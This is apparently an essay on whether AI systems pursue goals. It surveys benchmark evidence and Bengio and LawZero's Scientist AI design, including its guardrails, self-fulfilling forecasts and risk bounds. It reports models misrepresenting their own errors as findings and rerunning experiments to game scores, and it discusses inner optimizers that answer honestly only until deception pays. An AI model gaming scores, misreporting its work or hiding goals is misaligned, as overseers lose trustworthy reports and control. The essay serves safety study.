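Answering a single prompt is tool-like use, however the model was trained. Somebody at OpenAI chose the problem, the model returned some text, and people decided what to do with it. The release is therefore strong evidence that people can get new mathematics out of a system they use as a tool. It provides almost no evidence about whether the system has goals, because reinforcement learning might have given the model goals that it had no chance to act on while answering a geometry question.

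A problem posed in a single prompt can still require organized work. To prove something difficult, a model usually has to split the problem into parts and give up on approaches that fail. But someone else has defined what counts as finished, and a wrong turn wastes only computing time.

### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tested models on its own employees' work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe the first round, published in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They chose tasks Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand with the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch would have rejected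 or revised every piece of work.

One of the failures occurred when GPT-6 Astra tested other models in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human researcher could easily set the limit too low, but most would wonder why so many answers were blank.

Hong (2026) describes the second round, from November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It covered six models, none of which met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better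 work by people.

The last two habits may be connected, since a model that rates its first draft above a good human one is unlikely to revise it. If so, the model's weakness is in judging its work, and more persistence wouldn't help.

A longer test by Epoch supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe giving Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing on specialized chips to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 15% of the paper's gain after an adjustment for speed, apparently by copying earlier methods. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that chance would produce a better score, and their reasoning shows that they knew this. It's hard to describe that as a failure to pursue a goal, since they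 kept trying to raise their scores after they had run out of ways to improve their methods.

Later models, which had probably seen the paper in training, also fell short of its result, so they evidently had trouble carrying out an idea, not just finding one.

### From fixed puzzles to games without instructions

A comparison between mathematics and office work is hard to interpret because they differ in so many ways. The ARC-AGI tests allow a closer comparison. François Chollet, an AI researcher, began the series in 2019 to measure how well a system solves unfamiliar problems.

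ARC-AGI-2 consists of fixed puzzles. Each one shows a few coloured grids alongside the grids that a hidden rule turns them into. The test-taker is given all the necessary information at the start and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of simple video games, also called ARC-AGI-3, in which nobody tells the player the rules or the objective. The player has to try things, notice what happens, infer what counts as winning and then plan how to get there. The set has 135 games, 25 of them public, according to *Schema* (2026), which describes a system for playing them. Each game has several levels that combine its rules in harder ways.

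The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For a game with L levels, of which the player finishes the first k, it is

score = [1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + … + k × eₖ] / [1 + 2 + … + L], where e = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

Here h is the number of actions people needed on a level when they first played it, and a is the number the AI needed. Another rule stops efficient play on some levels from making up for levels the AI never finished. Suppose an AI finishes three of a game's four levels, matching people on the first two but needing twice as many actions on the third. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25) / 10, or 37.5%.

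When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but frontier models scored under 1%. The same generation of models was already good at the fixed puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Google reported a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored only 3% in May 2025, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a score of 24% for the winner of the 2025 competition, which limited computing power.

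| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best frontier models | – | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

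The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are in his earlier post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The last column is not comparable with the one before it. The company MindStudio, which analysed the September result on its blog, explains that GPT-6 Astra ran with an adapter, and that OpenAI's chart compared its score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as products such as ChatGPT may do anyway. Without something like it, a model has to work out its goal again on each turn.

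GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points higher with its adapted setup than with the standard one, using the same weights. If its adapter worked in the same way, much of the model's ability to keep pursuing a goal came from the scaffold.

Even on the standard setup, scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. The adapted systems now play more efficiently than people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels. On the public games, GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer actions than people, according to Ifeng's November 2026 report on its launch.

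### Was it a dissociation or a lag?

In March, solving problems and pursuing goals looked like clearly separate abilities, because the same generation of models could infer a hidden rule from examples but scored very low when it also had to find the goal. The scoring exaggerated this gap somewhat. The formula squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an AI that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as people would score 1%. A score that low shows that a model was very bad at reaching the goal efficiently, but not that it never worked out what the goal was.

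The gap had mostly closed by November, so it wasn't a fixed limit of this kind of system. It most likely arose because models had been trained much more on fixed problems than on interactive ones. Games are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the player has won. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's progress to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, though it doesn't separate their effects.

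The games also don't test every part of agency. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the player as choosing what to aim for based partly on its "own intrinsic drive". A high score can't show that a model has such a drive, since the model could infer the winning condition as it infers any other rule, then aim for it because it was instructed to play. The test is a good measure of flexible control and of the ability to discover a goal that someone else has set.

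METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that models do worse on at least one task that just needs an answer than on ARC-AGI-3, which is the opposite of what we would expect if pursuing goals were the main difficulty for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Scoring arguments takes judgement, but no long plan and no action in the world. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

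These results suggest that the important difference is whether a computer can check the work. A computer can check mathematics and games, but not philosophy or research design. Games belong in the first group even though they demand far more sustained pursuit of a goal than mathematics does. Epoch's results fit this too. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involve judgement or picking up a style from examples.

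Ease of testing can't be the whole explanation. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures from inside OpenAI, where agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models, even though code is one of the easier things to test.

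Epoch's November results also count against the view that a single ability explains everything. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on its office work. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. Ifeng reports a similar case, in which the model worked for seven days on rewriting a large piece of software for a tester and made no progress. One tester's project is weak evidence, but together with Epoch's comparison it suggests that two systems can be about equally good at set problems and differ a good deal at open-ended work, much as the songbirds that were best at opening containers weren't the best at holding back.

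The difference may not last. Epoch dropped one task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could already produce an acceptable chart in one attempt most of the time. If the two rounds are comparable, the top average rose from 65% to 82% in about six weeks. The share of paid freelance projects that AI agents complete acceptably has also risen steeply.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure puts tasks of very different lengths on one scale. For each task, mostly in software, METR pays skilled people to do it and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

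probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b).

In this formula, t is the time a person needs to do the task, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a horizon of 8 hours and a b of 1 would succeed at 80% of 2-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. It also reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. On coding and optimization, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR (2026) had already estimated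 a similar doubling time, 89 days, for the period since 2024.

A long time horizon does, in part, indicate a lot of agency. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its typical long task is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would still count as one-hour tasks, so OpenAI's 4,000 prompts would not add up to one very long task. An agent that completes 20-hour debugging jobs has to keep pursuing a goal while repeatedly changing its approach, so rising horizons are strong evidence that AI agents are getting better at goal organization.

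But the horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, and METR warns against reading it as how long an AI can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Some tasks that would take a person a long time also require only an answer. If a model proved a theorem from one prompt after mathematicians had worked on it for years, the task would be extremely long by human time, but the model would still be used as a tool.

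The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

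METR's results may not carry over well to ordinary work, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of task length based on METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from the models' benchmark scores, so the ratios depend on an extrapolation that METR didn't make. Even if the ratios are several times too high, the gap between well-specified tasks and ordinary work is still large.

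### Having an ability and using it

All these scores depend on both what a system can do and how fully it uses its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tries to separate the two. It defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

The tasks take place in a simulated world of blocks and require a model to gather information, think hard and carry out a plan. Suppose a model measures blocks accurately when measuring is all it has to do. The researchers can use its results on this and other small tasks to estimate how often it should succeed when it has to measure several blocks and then build the tallest tower. If it should succeed 80% of the time but manages only 60%, it is using only three quarters of its ability, perhaps because it stopped measuring too early.

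"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports that most of the models it tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance on them. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only moderately.

The study's main result resembles what Shallice and Burgess found in their patients, because most of the models had skills they didn't fully use when a task combined several of them. But it doesn't show that the models had almost no goals, since a model that measures carelessly is more like an employee who does the minimum than like a route planner. The models also date from early 2025, when METR's horizon was about an hour, so their results are weak evidence about agents that can complete tasks 27 times as long.

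*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines the model's internal activity. It makes controlled changes to a grid that an agent navigates to reach a target, and trains *probes*, small programs that try to read information from that activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the agent and the target, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If an agent took a wrong turn, researchers could use the probes to find out whether it had lost track of the target or was no longer heading for it. But the researchers set the target themselves, and the grid was a very simple world.

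### Do errors become more random?

A system that pursues a goal steadily should fail in a consistent way, if at all. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses this idea to ask whether capable models go wrong by pursuing the wrong thing or by being erratic. It gives a model the same task many times and splits the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from each other. The model's *incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 79, 80, 80 and 81 has a bias of 20 and a variance of 0.5, so its incoherence is close to zero. A model that answers 80, 90, 110 and 120 is right on average, so all its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 100%.

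The researchers applied this to models including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice science questions to programming. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent its failures were. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but were often equally or less coherent on hard ones. In an artificial setting, the researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple optimizer. Variance made up a larger share of the error as model size increased.

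Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4 has an incoherence of 20%. A larger model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 has an incoherence of 75%, but its total error is only 4, down from 20. Something similar has probably happened on long tasks. Agents couldn't have gone from one-hour tasks to 27-hour ones without becoming much more reliable overall, whatever share of their remaining mistakes is random.

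*The Hot Mess of AI* compares failures due to variance with industrial accidents and failures due to bias with pursuit of the wrong objective. Its results give some reason to expect more variance failures from AI on difficult work, at least for models like those it tested. But variance is also easier to remove than bias. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to a quarter and leaves the bias unchanged. A scaffold that runs several attempts and combines them could therefore make an erratic system much steadier without changing the model. If the model already leaned towards a wrong objective, the steadier system would pursue it more consistently.

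## How would a capable AI without goals be built?

The companies behind these systems want them to be good at pursuing goals, so the systems' scores can't show what would happen if a developer tried to leave goals out. People proposed leaving them out long before today's AI agents existed. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that studied the dangers of superhuman AI.

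### Tool AI and oracles

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. He said a tool can make the same calculation as an agent, working out which action would most increase some quantity, but it only displays the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. He thought a very powerful tool would be much safer than a very powerful agent, and that the institute had neglected the difference.

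Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the next month that keeping a person in charge of the last step would not solve the problem. Travel time is easy to define, and a driver can see whether a route runs through a lake, but a plan to cure a disease could have millions of consequences, far more than anyone could read about. The program would need a rule for choosing which plans to consider and which consequences to mention, and writing a good rule would take much of the same understanding of human values as building a safe agent.

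This objection is strongest against a tool that searches for the best plan, because something has to define "best". It is weaker against an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions, if people ask it only what is true. But an oracle's answers still affect the world through the people who act on them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that an oracle trying to maximize its long-term accuracy would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

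Bengio and colleagues write that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed. Their alternative, Scientist AI, is a way of training a system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. The design has four steps:

1. Developers rewrite the training data so that a claim becomes a record of who made it.
2. A neural network called the *Predictor* learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true.
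3. A second model, the *Explainer*, proposes hypotheses that could help to answer a question, and the Predictor judges them.
4. A scaffold decides whether to release the answer.

The names of the two components vary between papers. The 2025 paper divides the work between a world model and an inference machine, and Fornasiere and colleagues call the Explainer a generator and the Predictor an estimator.

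### Turning claims into records

LawZero calls the rewriting step *contextualization*. For example, "the bridge is closed" becomes "driver A posted at 8:10 that the bridge was closed". The new sentence is true as long as the driver posted it, even if the bridge is open. Whether the bridge is closed becomes a *latent variable*, something the system has to infer because it isn't recorded directly in the data.

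According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven mathematical results enter the data as facts. Everything else, including greetings and opinions about the best colour, is recorded as something someone communicated.

Suppose the bridge is closed one day in ten. When it is closed, a passing driver has an 80% chance of posting that it is, and when it is open, the driver has a 5% chance of posting this by mistake. After one such post, the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. A post from another driver who has seen the bridge raises it to 97%. But if the other driver only copied the original post, the probability should stay at 64%. The records therefore need to include the source and time of each claim.

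Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on that text would become more likely to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would learn more about the people who make the claim, but would not necessarily become more likely to agree with them. Similarly, it would treat text written by someone who schemes or fears death as evidence to explain, rather than learning to continue it.

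This works only if the Predictor learns what a plain statement of fact means, although most of its data consist of claims. The design therefore requires the Explainer to include the truth of each assertion among the possible explanations for it. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favor facts over imitation because one fact can explain many observations. For example, a bridge closure can explain dozens of posts, a traffic jam and a late bus.

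However, a Predictor could learn to treat "the bridge is safe" as meaning "engineers would say that the bridge is safe". The two readings give different answers only when engineers are wrong, which is when the records are least likely to show the difference. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor learns the intended reading, but treat this as something for developers to test, for example by checking whether its answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

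### A Predictor that averages over theories

The Predictor's target is a *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that someone should hold after starting from a *prior* (the probabilities before seeing the evidence) and taking all the evidence into account. For a theory about how the world works,

weight of the theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the weights of all the theories add up to 1. The term containing the length is the prior, which gives more weight to shorter theories. Suppose theory A takes 100 bits to write down and theory B takes 103, but B makes the data 16 times as probable. B's 3 extra bits divide its weight by 8 and its better fit multiplies it by 16, so B gets twice A's weight. If A implies a 1% risk that a new chemical is poisonous and B implies a 40% risk, the Predictor should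 answer 27%, which is the weighted average.

Ordinary training can produce a system that relies on a single explanation even when others fit equally well. A system that relied on explanation A would report a risk of 1%, and someone might act on that estimate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats this overconfidence as a danger in itself, particularly when a system has to judge whether an action is harmful.

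No computer could list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior. More computing power should then bring the Predictor closer to one fixed set of answers. They call such answers honest, meaning calibrated and not chosen for their effects. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are misleading or too sparse.

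The 2025 paper argues that such a system could be very capable without reinforcement learning. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players, improved by generating practice games from the rules. Similarly, a world model made of compact theories could generate as many practice questions as the developers had the computing power for, so a shortage of human text would not limit the Predictor.

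The paper acknowledges that the comparison is limited because people already know the exact rules of Go. Systems that have to learn the rules of their world have generally been less successful, and researchers have tried the proposed methods for finding theories only in narrow domains where the theories are short.

Scientist AI could also help design experiments. It would estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct, and people would choose which ones to run. If two theories are equally probable and predict opposite results, one experiment could be enough to choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues stress that the system would have no drive to find out which theory is correct. Without new data, it would keep averaging over both.

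### The Explainer and the scaffold

A neural network's immediate answer to a hard question is often poor, like a person's first guess. The Explainer therefore generates hypotheses for the Predictor to use in its answer. If the question is whether a delivery will arrive on time, the Explainer might generate the hypothesis that the bridge is closed. The Predictor then estimates that the bridge has a 30% chance of being closed, and that the delivery has a 10% chance of arriving on time if the bridge is closed and a 90% chance if it is open. The overall chance of arriving on time is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 66%. In practice the system would average over several sets of hypotheses.

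If the Predictor's immediate answer was 80%, at least one of its probabilities must be wrong, and training should penalize the inconsistency. If its probabilities were perfectly consistent, the final answer would be the same whichever hypotheses the Explainer suggested. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the Explainer be creative, or even produce self-serving arguments, as long as the Predictor judges them neutrally. But the Predictor's probabilities will never be perfectly consistent, so a biased Explainer could still influence an answer by choosing hypotheses that the Predictor misjudges.

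The scaffold then uses the Predictor again as a *guardrail*. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing that number, the scaffold has the Predictor estimate how likely some harm specified by the designers would be if it released the answer and if it withheld it. Releasing the answer carries a 30% chance of harm, so the scaffold returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

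Bengio and colleagues compare the two risks in log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. If the risk in LawZero's example would be 10% without the answer, releasing it raises the log-odds by about 1.35. A rise from 0.001% to 0.01% is a larger increase, about 2.3, so the measure is also sensitive to large relative increases in the risk of rare disasters. The scaffold withholds any answer for which the increase in log-odds reaches a chosen threshold.

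A series of answers could each stay below the threshold and still add up to a serious risk. The safety argument therefore depends on the further assumption that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable even if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. It also depends on saying nothing being the cautious choice, which isn't always true, for example in a hospital.

The scaffold should also reject questions with contradictory premises. The probability of an answer given a premise is the probability of both divided by the probability of the premise, so an impossible premise gives zero divided by zero. Training would then not constrain the answer, and according to the 2025 paper, a hidden goal could shape it.

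### Self-fulfilling forecasts

Even a system that only makes forecasts may be able to steer events. LawZero imagines a Brazilian footballer forecasting Brazil's results at the World Cup. He can make his forecast come true by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. An AI's forecasts can also affect the outcome if enough people act on them.

Suppose an AI publishes the probability that a bank will fail this week. If it publishes 50%, enough customers withdraw their money to give the bank a 50% chance of failing. If it publishes 2%, customers stay calm and the chance is 2%. Either forecast is perfectly calibrated once published.

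Developers often score forecasts by *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. When a forecast of p makes itself true, its expected log loss is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The expected loss is 0.693 for the 50% forecast and 0.098 for the 2% forecast. If developers train the AI on what happens to the bank afterwards, they will reward it for saying 2%, because that makes the bank's future easier to predict. Here the reward happens to favour a good outcome, but if a forecast of 98% would also come true, its expected loss would be 0.098 too. Training would then reward the AI equally for making collapse or rescue nearly certain, and less for leaving the outcome in doubt.

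Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed set of past records, which nothing it says about the bank can change. Its training would reward it for matching the probabilities that those records support, and never for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this *consequence-invariance*. The rule covers more than reinforcement learning. Developers also couldn't choose between versions of the Predictor by their track records after release, which is one of the most natural ways to judge a forecaster, because a version can earn a good record by making its forecasts come true.

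Developers could still add this week's events to a later Predictor's data as ordinary records. The rule also allows the Predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. The scaffold can send it the question, "If we published a forecast of q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" It then searches for values of q that equal the Predictor's answer, which here are 2% and 50%.

Something still has to choose between the forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold pick the one that leads to less harm, which is 2%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by picking the most uncertain forecast, which is 50%. Either way, the choice affects what happens to the bank, but it follows a written rule that people can inspect and change.

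The scaffold's question is also hard to answer well. Only one forecast gets published, so there is no record of what would have happened after the others. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the accuracy of such answers as an open problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking instead about an imaginary world in which nobody sees the answer. This removes the opportunity to steer events through the answer, but publishing the forecast may make it wrong.

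Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, in terms of swapping possible futures. A swap must leave the past unchanged and replace each future with one that was equally probable under the prior. A consequence-invariant Predictor gives the same answers after any such swap, so it can't favour one of two futures that have the same prior probability.

Their example is a marker that moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. The forecast influences the marker, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. If the Predictor forecasts a 60% chance of a step to the right, the chance becomes 60%. A Predictor with the goal of bringing the marker to +5 could forecast 75% whenever the marker was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. Consequence-invariance rules this out, because in the mirror image of the line the same Predictor would have to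 pull the marker towards −5.

But a Predictor that always pulled the marker towards zero would satisfy the definition, because zero is its own mirror image. The definition therefore excludes only some kinds of steering, depending on the world's symmetries. It also applies to the training process and not directly to the finished Predictor, which would inevitably make some lopsided errors.

### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

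Training never reaches the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also need to show that an imperfect Predictor is unlikely to be dangerous. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an acceptable amount, compared with never answering at all. Their central result is

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

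Suppose we generate an enormous number of Predictors with random weights and sort them into narrow bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior overall. R_shell is the proportion of dangerous Predictors in the band where that proportion is highest.

C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band of similar losses. If training at most tripled that share, C_bad would be 3.

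Suppose that no band has more than two dangerous Predictors per million, and that training multiplies this share by at most 50. After training, the dangerous share of every band is then at most 0.000002 × 50, or one in 10,000. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is an average of these shares, so it is also at most one in 10,000. But if training could multiply the share by 500,000, the bound would be 100%, which offers no reassurance.

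Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they don't prove it mathematically. In their view, C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, and R_shell should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors.

For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 crucial messages to each of 100 users before it allowed severe, large-scale harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

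However, the errors would not be independent, because the same weights produce all of the Predictor's answers. If the Predictor had wrongly learned that agreeing with users is harmless, it could make the same mistake in every conversation. Bengio and colleagues say their figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence, the example gives little idea of how small R_shell is.

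They also analyse an idealized case using geometry. Represent a Predictor's errors as an arrow, in a space with one dimension for each independent way to deviate from the posterior. All the Predictors in a band have arrows of the same length, but the arrows point in different directions. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and only 10 of them matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, those 10 dimensions account for 1% of an arrow's squared length on average. Suppose also that a Predictor is dangerous only if they account for at least 10%. Then

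dangerous share ≤ exp(−(d / 2) × D), where D = v ln(v / r) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − r)).

Here d is the number of dimensions (1,000), v is the threshold (0.1) and r is the average share (0.01). D is about 0.144, so the dangerous share is at most about e^(−72), which is less than one in 10^31. Even if training made dangerous Predictors a billion times as common, their share would still be less than one in 10^22. A real Predictor would have far more dimensions, which could make the bound even smaller.

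But the calculation assumes that the loss penalizes errors equally in every direction. If it penalized errors in the 10 harmful dimensions only a hundredth as much, Predictors with the same loss could have errors ten times as long in those dimensions, or a hundred times as large when squared. On average, the 10 harmful dimensions would then contribute about 1,000 units of squared length and the other 990 would contribute 990. The harmful share would be about half, so nearly every Predictor in the band would be past the 10% threshold. A penalty only eleven times weaker would put the typical Predictor at the threshold.

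Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can collapse in this way. This could easily happen if few training questions concerned the harm, because mistakes about it would then hardly affect the loss. Their design therefore requires training to give a minimum weight to the questions the guardrail will use. This should help with harms that the designers have thought of, but less with harms that nobody has specified.

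Measuring R_shell directly would be extremely difficult. A network with random weights would practically never answer as accurately as a trained one, so nobody could collect a sample from the bands that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

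They offer a weaker argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. This argument doesn't depend on C_bad or R_shell, but it leaves open how much computing power is enough and what might happen before then.

The bound also covers only harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it does not cover a single accidental mistake about whether a laboratory procedure is safe.

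### Could a goal hide inside the Predictor?

The most common worry about designs like this is that training might produce an *inner optimizer*, a process inside the network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Such a process could give accurate answers during training because accuracy kept it from being changed, then give false ones when they would help it achieve its goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training would not reward such a goal for its effects on the world. They add that the bound doesn't depend on where dangerous answers come from. An inner optimizer would still have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors to get past the guardrail, so a Predictor containing one would belong to the dangerous share that R_shell and C_bad are meant to limit.

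The second part of this reply is correct but only partly reassuring. An inner optimizer is a single cause that could coordinate thousands of errors, so the possibility that one exists is a reason to doubt that R_shell and C_bad are small. The bound can't resolve this doubt because both numbers are inputs to it.

A goal might also enter through the theories, since one that explains the data well could also include instructions to pursue a hidden aim. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the prior would count against such a theory, because 10 extra bits of instructions would divide its weight by 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the network needs for accurate predictions. These points are reasonable, but a factor of 1,024 is modest, because a theory can make up for it by fitting a large body of data only slightly better. The paper calls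 for more research on this threat.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the posterior can include a theory containing a malicious agent without itself being malicious, just as a detective can suspect someone of murder without being a murderer. If the evidence supported such a theory, an honest Predictor would give harm a higher probability, and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system to report what it has worked out internally. A Predictor might represent internally that a bridge is unsafe and still give a reassuring answer, perhaps because it was trained to match what inspectors wrote.

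Scientist AI's defence is to make its reasoning explicit. The Explainer states its hypotheses in ordinary language, the Predictor assigns each a probability, and those probabilities determine the final answer. A plausible explanation unrelated to the real reason for the answer should produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalizes. People can also ask follow-up questions about any step.

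Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could contain knowledge that never appears in words. They say their safety argument doesn't need a complete solution, because hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only if it leads to false answers about harm, and those count as errors in the bound. The argument again depends on R_shell and C_bad being small.

### What exists so far

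By December 2026, the mathematics was much further along than the engineering. The table summarizes the main parts of the case.

| Part of the case | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The risk of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
| Confident answers that the posterior doesn't support become rare with more training | Proved, if the Predictor approaches the posterior |
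| Plain statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, with tests proposed |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | Argued informally, not measured |
| The guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable over many answers | Assumed |
| A method for rewriting ordinary text as reliable records | Requirements set out, but no complete algorithm |

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety argument in July, proposed experiments to test these assumptions but reported no results. In late November, LawZero's *Research* page listed papers but no trained Predictor. One of those papers reports experiments in which existing language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. These experiments are relevant to whether a model could tell that it was in training, but they don't test Scientist AI.

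Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI's first use will be to monitor other AI systems and block actions that are too likely to cause harm.

That demonstration may not test the central idea. The 2025 plan was to adapt existing language models as guardrails first and train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. An adapted model would have learned to imitate people, and perhaps to please them, before LawZero began working on it. If it worked well as a guardrail, that would show the approach was useful, but someone would still have to train a Predictor from scratch to find out whether consequence-invariant training can produce a highly capable one without goals.

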